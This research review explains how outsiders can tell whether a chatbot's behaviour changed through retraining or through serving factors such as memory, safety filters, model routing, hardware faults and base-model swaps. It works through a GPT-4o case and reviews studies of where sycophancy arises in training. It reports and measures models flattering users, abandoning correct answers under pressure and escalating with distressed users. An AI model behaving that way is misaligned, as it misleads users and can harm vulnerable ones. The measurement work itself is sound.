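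A change in memory affects people with long histories, and a change in how the app shortens conversations affects long sessions. Neither should alter the first answer in a new account. A researcher can therefore ask the same questions in three settings: a temporary chat with memory off, the user's normal account, and a long or resumed session. A fault in all three could come from retraining, but a fault in only one suggests a problem with how the app handles context. To detect the Claude Code bug this way, the researcher would have needed to leave a session idle for over an hour and then compare it with a fresh one.

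OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex in October 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the Codex team found no single large fault. The team blamed several smaller problems and some gradual shifts in behaviour, which new features such as compaction had partly encouraged. Compaction replaces the older part of a long conversation with a shorter version.

A developer's search can also miss a fault. According to *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a self-published account by the user johnzfitch, the release of 1 October 2025 introduced a fault in the part of Codex that runs on users' computers. The user reported it on 8 January 2026, more than two months after OpenAI published the findings of its own search.

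### Safety filters

A safety filter is a separate program, often a small model, that checks the user's prompt or the chatbot's answer and can replace the answer with a refusal. A trained refusal, by contrast, comes from the chatbot's own weights. Stricter filters can make a chatbot less useful without changing what the model would have written.

Refusals produced by filters tend to look different from refusals the model learned in training. Filters usually give the same stock message for every question, and may remove an answer after part of it has appeared on the screen. They react mainly to the text itself, so a request to translate a dangerous passage may trigger one as easily as a request for help carrying it out. Trained refusals vary more in wording, often mention the request, and depend more on what the user wants to do. These signs are not conclusive. In the comparison of GPT-4 snapshots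 from 2023, for example, refusals became short and mostly unexplained, which could be the result of either a filter or training.

Querying the filter separately helps where the provider allows it. OpenAI offers developers a moderation endpoint, which labels text as acceptable or not without answering it. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracks how often this endpoint and OpenAI's GPT models flag the text of Wikipedia pages over time. If the endpoint began to flag more pages while the model's own refusals stayed the same, the filter would be the more likely cause.

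That study also shows how easily the results in such a series can stop being comparable. Its GPT results come from GPT-4.1 in July 2025 and from GPT-5 from August onward, so a jump between those months could be due to the new model alone. The endpoint name, omni-moderation-latest, is also an alias, and the filter that developers can query may not be the one in ChatGPT.

The other useful test is to send a refused prompt to the model snapshot through the API. If the snapshot answers it, the app's filter or system prompt probably caused the refusal. If the snapshot also refuses, the refusal may come from training, but the API can have its own filters.

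### Routing to another model

In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a router that sent messages on sensitive or emotional subjects to a different model, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. In an unreviewed analysis, *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, the user lex-au writes that OpenAI had mentioned routing for "acute distress" on 2 September. On 27 September, users reported that technical data from the app named an undocumented model, gpt-5-chat-safety.

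Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded the next day in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. He said that the switch was temporary and applied to single messages, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that users could not turn the routing off or easily tell when it happened.

Routing turns a measurement of one model into a measurement of a mixture. If the chosen model flatters the user in a share p of its answers, the substitute does so in a share q, and the router redirects a share s of messages, then

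measured rate = (1 − s)·p + s·q

Suppose a chatbot's original model flatters users in 30% of its replies and a second model does so in 5%. If a router starts sending 40% of test prompts to the second model, the measured rate becomes 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5%, or 20%. Flattery appears to fall by a third, although neither model has changed. Because the router reacts to the subject, this effect would appear in a test with distressed users but not in one with mathematics problems.

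OpenAI also retrained the model itself that autumn. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that an update to ChatGPT's default model on 3 October, five days after Turley's statement, cut undesirable responses to people in distress by 65–80%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says that the company had taught the model to recognise distress and calm the conversation. A comparison of ChatGPT's answers to distressed users in mid-September and mid-October would therefore have measured the combined effect of the router and the retraining.

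Kirgis and colleagues ran their tests in early October, in the middle of these changes. GPT-4o showed less harmful behaviour in the app than through the API, and scored about 40 times as high for suggesting outside help. In the app, helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour in three of the five conversations about mania or psychosis, but in none of the five about conspiracies. One research assistant noted that GPT-4o recommended professional help early in a conversation, then suddenly began to escalate after about the seventh turn.

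A router that reacts to signs of distress in individual messages could produce all of this. The system prompt could also differ between the app and the API, and the published results do not identify which model wrote each answer. Outsiders cannot test the router at scale, because nothing indicates that it is active in the API.

In the app, a researcher can record the model name for each message wherever the interface or its technical data gives one. Asking the chatbot is less reliable, because the router chooses a model for each message and might send a neutral question about model names to a different model from the one that wrote the previous answer. Without names, the best evidence that the router switched models is an abrupt change of style within a conversation that coincides with a change of subject.

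### Numerical precision and hardware faults

Companies can save memory by storing a model's weights with fewer digits. This is called quantisation, and it changes the weights slightly without any training. It can be hard to detect. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compared three statistical tests, and none could reliably distinguish 8-bit versions of two open models, Gemma and Mistral, from the originals. A change that small is also unlikely to explain an obvious decline.

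APIs that return token probabilities allow more sensitive tests. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) can detect a single step of fine-tuning using one token of input and one of output. But a test this sensitive may also react to changes in the provider's software or hardware. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists fine-tuning, quantisation, a new system prompt and further reinforcement learning among the changes a deployed model can undergo. A positive result shows that something changed but doesn't identify the change.

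Hardware and software faults can do much more damage. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made Claude worse between August and early September 2025:

- **Misrouted requests.** From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for prompts of up to a million tokens. A routine change on 29 August made this far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests.
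- **Corrupted output.** From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally made very unsuitable tokens likely. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and code contained obvious syntax errors.
- **Lost tokens.** Parts of the calculation ran at 16-bit precision and others at 32-bit, so they could disagree about which next token was most probable, and the best one sometimes disappeared. Anthropic had worked around this in December 2024. When it removed the workaround in August 2025, it exposed a deeper fault in the method for finding the most probable tokens.

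Comparing the app's and the API's responses to the same prompts could easily have missed these bugs, because they affected both. A better test would have been to send the prompts to the same model on another company's servers. The corrupted output and lost tokens did not affect Amazon's or Google's cloud platforms, and misrouting affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform.

Average accuracy can also hide a fault of this kind. If misrouted answers were correct 20 percentage points less often, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.16 points with 0.8% of requests misrouted, and by 3.2 points with 16% misrouted. The comparison of 200 questions described earlier could reliably detect only changes of nearly 10 points or more. Yet some users were affected much more than the average suggests, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. About 30% of the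 people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message misrouted. Anthropic's own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

Faults like these have other signs. The same prompt may work once and fail the next time, and several models may get worse within days of each other, whereas retraining normally affects every request to one version. The provider may also post a public incident report, such as Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), which reported on 12 September that one fault had also affected Opus 3.

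Users often suspect that companies serve a weaker model at busy times. Anthropic denies ever reducing quality because of demand or the time of day. Wang and colleagues found little sign of it in the seven systems they tested, where the hour of the day accounted for less than 0.11% of the variation in whether answers were correct.

### Comparing the app with the API

An outsider can check most of the serving layer at once by sending the same prompts to the app and to an API snapshot of the same model:

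1. Choose a dated snapshot rather than an alias.
2. Turn off memory, web search and other tools in the app, and start a new chat for every prompt.
3. Set the API's reasoning effort to match the app, and run it both with and without the published or recovered system prompt.
4. Send each prompt to both at nearly the same time, several times over.
5. Remove formatting from the answers and score them all in the same way.
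6. Repeat everything after the suspected change.

Wang and colleagues followed most of these steps once, between March and May 2026, with five runs per question. All seven systems scored lower in the app than through the API, by 3.4 points on average and by 11.9 on the sycophancy test. The gap varied enough that it could change the result of a version comparison. Through the API, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking scored almost the same on WinoGrande, at 94.4% and 94.0%. In the app they scored 87.1% and 75.0%, a 12-point fall that API testing would not have shown.

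The direction of the gap between API and app is also unpredictable. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave personality questionnaires to seven models and found less hostility through the API, although one might expect an app to have stronger safety measures. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how far chatbots accepted a pseudo-scientific claim. GPT-4.1 scored 34.7 through the API and 12.6 on the web, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 15.0 through the API and 35.7 on the web.

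Repeating the test over time is more informative than running it once. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast gave the pseudo-scientific claim similar scores through the API (74.8) and on the web (71.7). In a later round, the API score was still about 75, but the web version mostly gave zeros and averaged 5.5. Since the API score barely changed, the most likely cause of the drop is a change that xAI, Grok's developer, made only to the web version.

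| Result of repeating the test | Likeliest explanation | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| The app changes, the snapshot does not | System prompt, effort, memory, filters or routing | The company gave the app new weights |
| The app and the same snapshot both change | A fault in shared infrastructure | The company changed the weights behind a fixed name |
| Two snapshots differ under identical settings | Different weights | The API's filters or servers treat them differently |

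The test's main weakness is that outsiders cannot confirm that the app and the snapshot have the same weights. They also cannot see whether an account is in an A/B test, and a recovered system prompt may be incomplete. Some providers' terms restrict automated use of their apps, which makes large samples harder to collect.

Even with the visible settings matched using recovered prompts, the app and the API still differed by 6.4 points on average, and nobody has explained why. If a new app version scores a few points lower than the old one, API tests cannot show whether retraining caused the fall. Comparing two dated snapshots through the API, with the same effort setting and no system prompt, gives much better evidence that the weights differ, but it does not show how large the difference is for app users.

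## Ruling out a different base model: GPT-4o in November 2024

Even when two snapshots clearly have different weights, a reward signal may not have caused the difference in their results. The developer may have replaced the base model, perhaps with a smaller one that costs less to run. A smaller model usually does worse on hard tests, but it can still win more votes than the old one if the developer tunes it well for conversation. Over-optimisation would also produce lower test scores and more votes. After OpenAI released a new GPT-4o on 20 November 2024, the model's votes went up and some of its test scores went down, but it also generated text about twice as fast, which over-optimisation does not explain.

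### Higher votes, lower scores

OpenAI announced the new version as a better creative writer that also handled uploaded files better. It had spent the previous week on Chatbot Arena as "anonymous-chatbot" and collected about 8,000 votes. Neowin's *OpenAI releases updated GPT-4o model that reclaims the No.1 spot* (2024) reports that it ranked first with 1361 points, and also ranked first with style control, which adjusts for length and formatting. Its creative writing score was 1402, up from 1365 for the previous version. On the Arena's scale, a 37-point lead means winning about 55% of votes. The model also rose from fourth to third in the mathematics ranking.

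A day after the release, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis published much less favourable results, reported in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's latest model may be a regression in performance* (2024). The new version scored 71 on the company's quality index, down from 77 for the August snapshot and level with the much cheaper GPT-4o mini. Its score fell from 51% to 39% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and from 78% to 69% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Output speed rose from about 80 tokens per second to about 180. OpenAI's models are often faster on launch day, but Artificial Analysis had never seen the speed double, and it concluded that the new model was probably smaller. It advised developers to test carefully before moving work from the August version.

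The fall in the index adds little to the two test results. According to Artificial Analysis' *AI Review 2024 Highlights*, published the following month, the index was the average of GPQA Diamond, a 500-problem version of MATH, and tests of academic knowledge (MMLU) and programming (HumanEval). The 12-point fall on GPQA Diamond and the 9-point fall on MATH therefore lower the index by 3 and 2.25 points, which together make up nearly all of its 6-point fall.

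Coagulopath's blog post *The Fate of GPT-4o* blamed both causes, arguing that OpenAI had tuned the model aggressively to win votes and had also made it smaller. However, the post overstates the gain in votes. It gives the November version 1360 points and the first GPT-4o 1285, and concludes that voters preferred the newer one 70% of the time, but a 75-point lead means about 61%.

### How size affects speed and knowledge

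A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the hardware has to read weights from memory. When this reading is the bottleneck, the highest possible speed is roughly

tokens per second = memory bandwidth / size of the weights used per token

Suppose a group of chips can read 8,000 gigabytes per second and the model uses 100 gigabytes of weights for each token. The model can then write at most 80 tokens per second. To write 180 per second on the same chips, it would have to use only about 44 gigabytes of weights per token. If a model's speed doubles, that is therefore a reasonable sign that the model is smaller.

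But a company can also speed up an unchanged model by using faster chips, letting fewer users share each chip, or storing the weights with fewer digits. It can also use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once.

A model's speed also depends on its design. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token, so it can become faster by using fewer of them while its total size stays the same. In a post about an earlier gain in GPT-4o's speed, Artificial Analysis itself suggested that OpenAI might be using a very large model of this type.

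Factual knowledge depends more on the total number of parameters, because a model stores facts in its weights and a smaller model has less room for rare facts. Developers often make small models by distillation, which means training them to imitate a larger model's output. Distillation passes on common skills and style better than obscure facts, many of which never appear in the training examples.

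The results table in *simple-evals* (2024), OpenAI's public testing code, shows that a small model can come close to a larger one on skills while falling far behind it on facts. GPT-4o mini scored 70.2% on MATH, less than six points below the August GPT-4o. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it scored 9.5%, while the August GPT-4o scored 40.1%. Better reasoning does not close this gap, since the small reasoning model o3-mini scored 74.9% on GPQA, far above any version of GPT-4o, but only 13.4% on SimpleQA.

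The November GPT-4o scored 38.8% on SimpleQA, 1.3 points below the August version, so OpenAI is very unlikely to have replaced GPT-4o with a model as small as GPT-4o mini. It could still have switched to a moderately smaller model, or to one that uses fewer of its weights per token.

This result also counts against Coagulopath's claim that much of the model's "deep knowledge" had vanished. In one of the blog's examples, GPT-4o listed the levels of a 1997 computer game less accurately than the original GPT-4 did. The blog did not compare the August and November 2024 versions of GPT-4o on its examples, so they do not show that the model lost knowledge between those versions.

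### Outside signs of a new base model

OpenAI has not disclosed the size of any version of GPT-4o, so outsiders must rely on indirect evidence. The table lists the SimpleQA scores, later speed measurements, and the prices and knowledge cutoffs (the dates when the training data ends) that Artificial Analysis gives.

| | May 2024 | August 2024 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later speed, tokens per second | 124 | 97 | 145–187 |
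| Price per million tokens, input / output | $5 / $15 | $2.50 / $10 | $2.50 / $10 |
| Knowledge cutoff | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| SimpleQA | 39.0% | 40.1% | 38.8% |

The November version was still faster than the August version in measurements after launch day. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-4o (Nov '24) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gave 150 tokens per second, and Artificial Analysis recorded 187 on another occasion. Design for Online's *OpenAI: GPT-4o (2024-08-06)*, which republishes Artificial Analysis' data, gives 97 for the August version. These figures make the newer version about 1.5 to 1.9 times as fast, down from 2.25 times on launch day, though the readings may come from different dates.

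Speed is a poor guide to a model's size. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-4o (May '24)* lists the May version at 124 tokens per second, faster than the August version. If speed depended only on size, the August version would be the largest of the three. Yet OpenAI charged 50% less for input and 33% less for output than it had for the May version, as *Higher Performance, Lower Prices* reports. OpenAI may have sold a larger model at a lower price, but it is at least as likely that the speeds differ because OpenAI ran the two models differently.

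The price did not change in November, but this is only weak evidence against a smaller model, because a company that reduces its costs can keep its price and earn more.

The unchanged knowledge cutoff is somewhat better evidence that OpenAI kept the same base model, because developers usually include newer text when they pre-train again. But a smaller model distilled from the old one could have the same cutoff. The stated cutoff may also be out of date, so a researcher should ask both versions about events from successive months to see when each one's knowledge ends.

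A changed tokenizer is another sign of a new base model. The tokenizer splits text into tokens, and a model learns separate weights for each token in its vocabulary, so developers rarely change the tokenizer without pre-training a new model. Many APIs report how many tokens a prompt contains, so a tester can send two versions the same long passage, with some unusual words and a few languages. If the counts differ, the base model is probably new. Equal counts are much weaker evidence that the base model is the same, because different models can share a tokenizer, as GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini do.

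### Four measurements of the same change

Other measurements do not confirm the large fall that Artificial Analysis reported on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's table shows a smaller fall, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests, found almost none. Epoch AI's figures are in its *GPT-4o (Aug 2024)* and *GPT-4o (Nov 2024)*.

| Measurement | GPQA, August → November | Mathematics, August → November |
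|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis at launch | 51% → 39% | 78% → 69% |
| OpenAI | 53.1% → 46.0% | 75.9% → 68.5% |
| Epoch AI | 49% → 48% | 53% → 50% |
| Artificial Analysis, later figures | 52.1% → 54.3% | 79.5% → 75.9% |

Epoch AI used only the hardest level of MATH, so its mathematics scores are lower than the others. Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (May 2024)* gives 49% on GPQA Diamond for the first version, so the three versions were practically equal by this measurement.

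The later figures from Artificial Analysis come from Design for Online and another aggregator, LLMBase's *o1 vs GPT-4o (Nov '24)*. Aggregators can introduce errors. LLMBase lists 0.0% for the November version on a test of reasoning over long documents, where the August version scored 35%, and this is more likely a missing result than a real one. If the aggregators copied the GPQA figures correctly, the August version's score barely changed between the two measurements, but the November version's rose from 39% to 54.3%. In that case the original 39% is the outlier, and the most dramatic evidence of a decline depends on it.

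Epoch AI also combines many tests into an overall index, on which the November version scores 129, the August version 127 and the May version 128. These differences are too small to mean anything, since Epoch AI's earlier score of 129 for the August version had a 90% confidence interval from 123 to 130.

Mathematics scores fell by between 3 and 9 points in all four measurements, so a modest decline in mathematics is probably real. But in OpenAI's table, the programming score stayed at 90.2% and reading comprehension rose by 1.7 points, while academic knowledge fell by 3 points.

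OpenAI may have deliberately accepted somewhat weaker mathematics in GPT-4o for the sake of better writing, which could explain this mixture. It advertised the update for its writing, and people with harder problems could already use o1-preview, which scored 85.5% on MATH.

### How the same test can give different results

GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions. If each version had answered them once, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 5 percentage points. A fall of 12 points would then be 2.4 standard errors, and OpenAI's fall of 7 points would be only 1.4. Repeated runs and question-by-question comparison reduce the error. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on this test but still puts the standard error of its GPQA scores at around 2 to 3 points. Chance could therefore explain much of the difference between OpenAI's 7-point fall and Epoch AI's 1-point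 fall.

Testers also use different settings. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI's code gives GPT-4o a system prompt describing it as a helpful assistant and sets the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0.5. Epoch AI uses no system prompt and the API's default temperature. Epoch AI blames such choices for the difference between the 65% that Anthropic reported for the October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond and the 55% that Epoch AI measured.

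This explains why two testers can disagree about one model, but not why they disagree about a change between versions. The same settings should affect both versions about equally, unless one version is more sensitive to them.

Formatting can lower one version's score more than the other's, as it did in the 2023 tests of GPT-4's programs. Under Epoch AI's rules, an answer that is not in the form "Answer: C" scores zero, which is why the model Yi-34B-Chat scored 15% on a test where guessing gives 25%. Suppose the November GPT-4o chose the right option 54% of the time, but the scoring program could not find the letter in 28% of its replies. Its measured score would be 0.72 × 54%, or about 39%.

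Nobody has shown that this happened in November 2024, but it is plausible because OpenAI had just tuned the model to write more naturally, and Artificial Analysis later had to correct its scoring of Llama 4 for a similar reason. A fault in the launch-day service is also possible. Epoch AI found that outside companies run newly released open models less reliably than established ones, but this evidence applies less directly because OpenAI was running its own model.

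Epoch AI publishes the raw replies for GPQA Diamond, so anyone can check whether the scoring program parsed them incorrectly.

*GPT-4o Performance*, a small comparison by the software company Unique, suggests that the two versions differed more in wording than in substance. Reviewers compared answers to investors' questions without knowing which version wrote them. They judged the August and November answers meaningfully different in 2% of cases, compared with 1% in a null test of two answers from the November version. The August and November answers were identical in 6% of cases, compared with 18% for two November answers. The November version also tended to elaborate more. But the models could look up the answers in documents, so the test would reveal little about lost knowledge or weaker mathematics.

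### Whether the votes and the tests concern the same models

Neowin reports that OpenAI offered the new model to developers as the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-11-20 and through the alias chatgpt-4o-latest, and that the Arena had tested it as ChatGPT-4o (20241120). The Arena's voters and the benchmark testers therefore probably used the same new weights, although the system prompts may have differed.

The benchmark and Arena comparisons used different old versions of GPT-4o. The benchmarks compare the new model with the August API snapshot. The previous version in second place on the Arena was almost certainly a later ChatGPT model, which Coagulopath lists as chatgpt-4o-latest-0903. RankedAGI gives the August snapshot an Arena score of 1265, much too low for second place.

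On LiveBench, a general test of ability, Coagulopath reports scores of 56.0 for the August snapshot, 54.3 for the September ChatGPT model and 52.8 for the November version. More than half of the decline from August to November had already happened by the September model. The score fell by only about 1.5 points between the September and November versions, which are the two that the Arena compared. On Aider's programming test, the August and November versions both scored 71.4%, and the September model scored 72.2%.

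Combining the Arena gain with the full benchmark fall since August therefore exaggerates how far approval and quality diverged in one update. A fair comparison would use Arena votes and benchmark results for the same two versions.

### Weighing the explanations with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how much each piece of evidence should change a person's confidence in an explanation. The probability of an explanation H after seeing evidence E is

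P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

P(H) is the probability of H before seeing the evidence, and P(E | H) is how likely the evidence would be if H were true. P(E) is the sum of P(H) × P(E | H) over all explanations.

The four explanations below are over-optimisation alone, a smaller model alone, both, and neither. "Neither" includes ordinary improvements, deliberate trade-offs and faster servers. All the numbers are illustrative guesses, and the calculation assumes that the three pieces of evidence are independent under any one explanation.

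| Explanation | Before the evidence | Higher votes | Lower benchmarks | Doubled speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-optimisation only | 20% | 80% | 40% | 10% |
| Smaller model only | 20% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Both | 10% | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| Neither | 50% | 60% | 10% | 10% |

Multiplying across the row for "both" gives 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.0336. The other rows give 0.0064 for over-optimisation only, 0.0288 for a smaller model only and 0.0030 for neither. Dividing each by the total of 0.0718 gives 47% for both, 9% for over-optimisation only, 40% for a smaller model only and 4% for neither. The probability of over-optimisation is therefore 56%, and that of a smaller model is 87%.

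If the benchmarks did not really fall, the calculation uses the opposite likelihoods, such as 20% instead of 80% for "both". The results change a great deal.

| Evidence | Over-optimisation | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% |
| Higher votes, doubled speed, lower benchmarks | 56% | 87% |
| Higher votes, doubled speed, benchmarks ignored | 43% | 66% |
| Higher votes, doubled speed, no fall in benchmarks | 28% | 43% |

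Without the benchmark fall, over-optimisation is slightly less likely than it was before any evidence. A person who is unsure about the fall can take a weighted average of the two results. If w is the probability that it was real, then

P(over-optimisation) = w × 56% + (1 − w) × 28%

With w at 50% this gives 42%, and with w at 30% it gives 36%.

The SimpleQA result updates these probabilities in the same way. Suppose steady factual knowledge has a 90% chance if the model's size did not change and a 30% chance if it shrank. The result then divides the odds of a smaller model by three, so the probability of one falls from 87% to 69% if the benchmark fall was real, and from 43% to 20% if it was not. The probability of over-optimisation changes by less than three points in either case, because training on a reward should have little effect on how many facts a model knows.

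These probabilities also depend on other guesses. If OpenAI often doubles the speed of an unchanged model, the 10% figures for speed should be 30%. The probability of a smaller model then falls from 87% to 69%, but the probability of over-optimisation stays close to 56%. If a smaller model has a 60% rather than a 40% chance of winning more votes, the probability of over-optimisation falls to 46%.

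Checking the replies behind the 39% score would be more useful for detecting over-optimisation in this release than finding out the model's size. With all three pieces of evidence, the probability of over-optimisation would be 68% if OpenAI confirmed that the size had not changed, and 54% if it confirmed a smaller model. If the size had not changed but the benchmark fall turned out to be a measurement error, the probability would be only 26%.

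## Finding which stage of training changed the behaviour

Suppose an outsider has good evidence that two versions of a chatbot have different weights but the same base model, and the newer one is more sycophantic. The change could still have come from preference tuning, from later reinforcement learning, or from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which uses no reward signal. Commercial developers release only the finished model, so outsiders cannot test these stages separately. But some developers of open models release a checkpoint after every stage, so anyone can ask each checkpoint the same questions and see after which stage the behaviour appeared.

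### The belief that RLHF causes sycophancy

Researchers have usually blamed sycophancy on RLHF, because raters tend to reward agreement. The usual citation is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023), which found sycophancy in many of the assistants then in use. It also found that people and reward models often preferred well-written sycophantic answers.

An earlier study, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez and colleagues, 2022), had suggested the opposite. It gave models a user's stated views and tested whether the models agreed with them. Large models did so after pre-training alone, and RLHF neither added to this nor removed it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reviews later work, which gave mixed results. One group found sycophancy in large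 base models from Google, and more of it after instruction tuning, a form of SFT. But the blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of Perez and colleagues' tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy.

Yao and colleagues point out that Sharma and colleagues started from a model that had already gone through instruction tuning. Sharma and colleagues' results are good evidence that raters reward sycophancy, but they can't show how sycophantic the model was before anyone rated its answers.

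### Three open models, stage by stage

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each main stage of training in three small models. Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B went through SFT, DPO and RLVR, and Tülu 3 started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base model. Hugging Face's SmolLM3 3B went through SFT and then APO, a relative of DPO. To make the final model, its developers merged the result with an earlier checkpoint specialised in long documents.

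The researchers used three benchmarks. One of them, SycEval, tests whether a model gives up a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question. For each correct answer, another language model writes a wrong answer with false evidence for it. The tester presents this to the model in eight ways, from a plain contradiction to a citation of a made-up paper. Four come after the model's answer, and four come before the question in a new conversation. The score is the share of attempts that turn a right answer into a wrong one.

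The Perez benchmark uses the questions from the 2022 study. Each prompt introduces a person with stated views on philosophy, politics or language research, and ends with a related question that has two possible answers. The score is the share of clear answers that match the person's views, so 50% is neutral.

ELEPHANT covers personal advice and questionable assumptions. GPT-4o judges whether each reply validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing of the problem. The score below averages four such rates.

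| Benchmark and model | Base | After SFT | After preference tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval, SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval, Olmo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval, Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Perez, SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Perez, Olmo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Perez, Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
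| ELEPHANT, SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT, Olmo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT, Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In every row, the SFT checkpoint's score is at least 92% of the preference-tuned model's. Preference tuning raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that pre-training and SFT establish most of a model's sycophancy, and that preference tuning has a smaller and less consistent effect.

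On SycEval, the Olmo 3 base model gave up its correct answer in 78.4% of attempts. SFT reduced this to 60.5%, DPO raised it by 3.3 points to 63.8%, and RLVR raised it by another 4.1 points to 67.9%. But the DPO increase combines a rise on mathematics, from 46.9% to 53.5%, with a fall on medical questions, from 86.7% to 82.2%.

A ratio near 100% shows that preference tuning changed the score little. It does not show that SFT created the behaviour, since on SycEval all three base models scored higher than their SFT checkpoints. On the Perez benchmark, the ratio understates later changes because a model with no tendency to agree would still score 50%. Olmo 3's SFT checkpoint has 85% of the final model's score (79.6/93.5), but only 68% if both scores are measured from 50% (29.6/43.5).

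The models also differed in ways the overall count doesn't show. Three of the four increases were in Olmo 3, where DPO raised all three scores. The largest increase after SFT was also in Olmo 3, where RLVR added 11.7 points on the Perez benchmark. RLVR does not use human ratings, so raters' preference for agreement does not obviously explain this increase.

Averaging hides changes within ELEPHANT too. Some of its prompts are forum posts whose writers other members judged to be in the wrong. On these prompts, DPO made Olmo 3 avoid direct guidance 18.1 points more often but accept the writer's framing 17.2 points less often. The average in the table excludes both measures.

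The large increases on ELEPHANT at the SFT stage also need some caution. Only 15–48% of the base models' replies to requests for advice were coherent and relevant, and the table's base scores count only those. Part of the increase may come from learning to write like an assistant, which includes sympathising with the user. Still, the SFT checkpoints went far beyond what people do. Olmo 3's SFT checkpoint validated the user's feelings in 84% of its replies to open-ended requests for advice, compared with 19% for human replies.

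### A different result for Olmo 3

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, tested the same Olmo 3 checkpoints and concluded that sycophancy emerges mainly at the DPO stage. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in their study answered correctly. They then challenged each answer in 11 ways, such as asking "Are you sure?" or claiming that a textbook disagreed, but never suggested another answer. The model gave up its answer in 12.5% of cases after SFT and 31.6% after DPO.

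The wording of the challenges explains much of the conflict with Yang and colleagues. In an appendix, Blank and colleagues report results for six further challenges that, like every challenge in SycEval, named a specific wrong option. The SFT checkpoint gave way to these 97.5% of the time, so DPO could hardly raise the rate further.

| Test of Olmo 3 7B | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
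| Blank and colleagues, no answer named | 12.5% | 31.6% | 33.0% |
| Blank and colleagues, wrong answer named | 97.5% | 96.7% | 94.5% |
| SycEval, mathematics | 46.9% | 53.5% | 60.6% |
| SycEval, medicine | 86.7% | 82.2% | 81.6% |

The tests also differed in their questions and in how the models answered them. Blank and colleagues used fairly easy questions and made the models reply with a single letter. Yang and colleagues let the models write several hundred words, had another model judge the replies, and tested each checkpoint on whichever questions it had answered correctly. Neither group varied these choices one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

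Both groups found that DPO reduced sycophancy in Tülu 3, from 50.9% to 45.1% on SycEval and from 11.4% to 7.0% when Blank and colleagues challenged the model without naming an answer. DPO therefore had opposite effects on two models in the same test.

### Why DPO had opposite effects

Blank and colleagues trace the difference to the models that wrote the preference data. For about half of Olmo 3's pairs of answers, the developers took the preferred answer from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. On the challenges that named no answer, the larger model gave way 13.6% of the time and the smaller one 0.6%. DPO trains a model to be more like the source of the preferred answers and less like the source of the rejected ones, so it can pass on the larger model's greater tendency to give way along with the quality of its answers.

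To test this, the researchers kept the prompts and the training method the same and changed only which models wrote the answers. Across 15 such pairs of models, they compared the trained model's sycophancy with

ln(s_C / s_R)

where s_C is the rate at which the writer of the chosen answers gives way, and s_R is the rate for the writer of the rejected answers. This quantity explained 76% of the variation. For the original pair it is ln(13.6/0.6), or about 3.1, and the trained model gave way in more than a third of cases. When the researchers swapped the two writers, so that the value became −3.1, the rate fell to 0.6%, well below the SFT checkpoint's 12.5%.

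They also retrained Tülu 3 from its SFT checkpoint, using its original DPO prompts but answers from the two Qwen models. The sycophancy rate rose from 11.4% to 27.0%, whereas the official DPO training had lowered it to 7.0%. The same method can therefore raise or lower sycophancy depending on the data, so knowing that a change appeared at the preference stage doesn't identify its cause.

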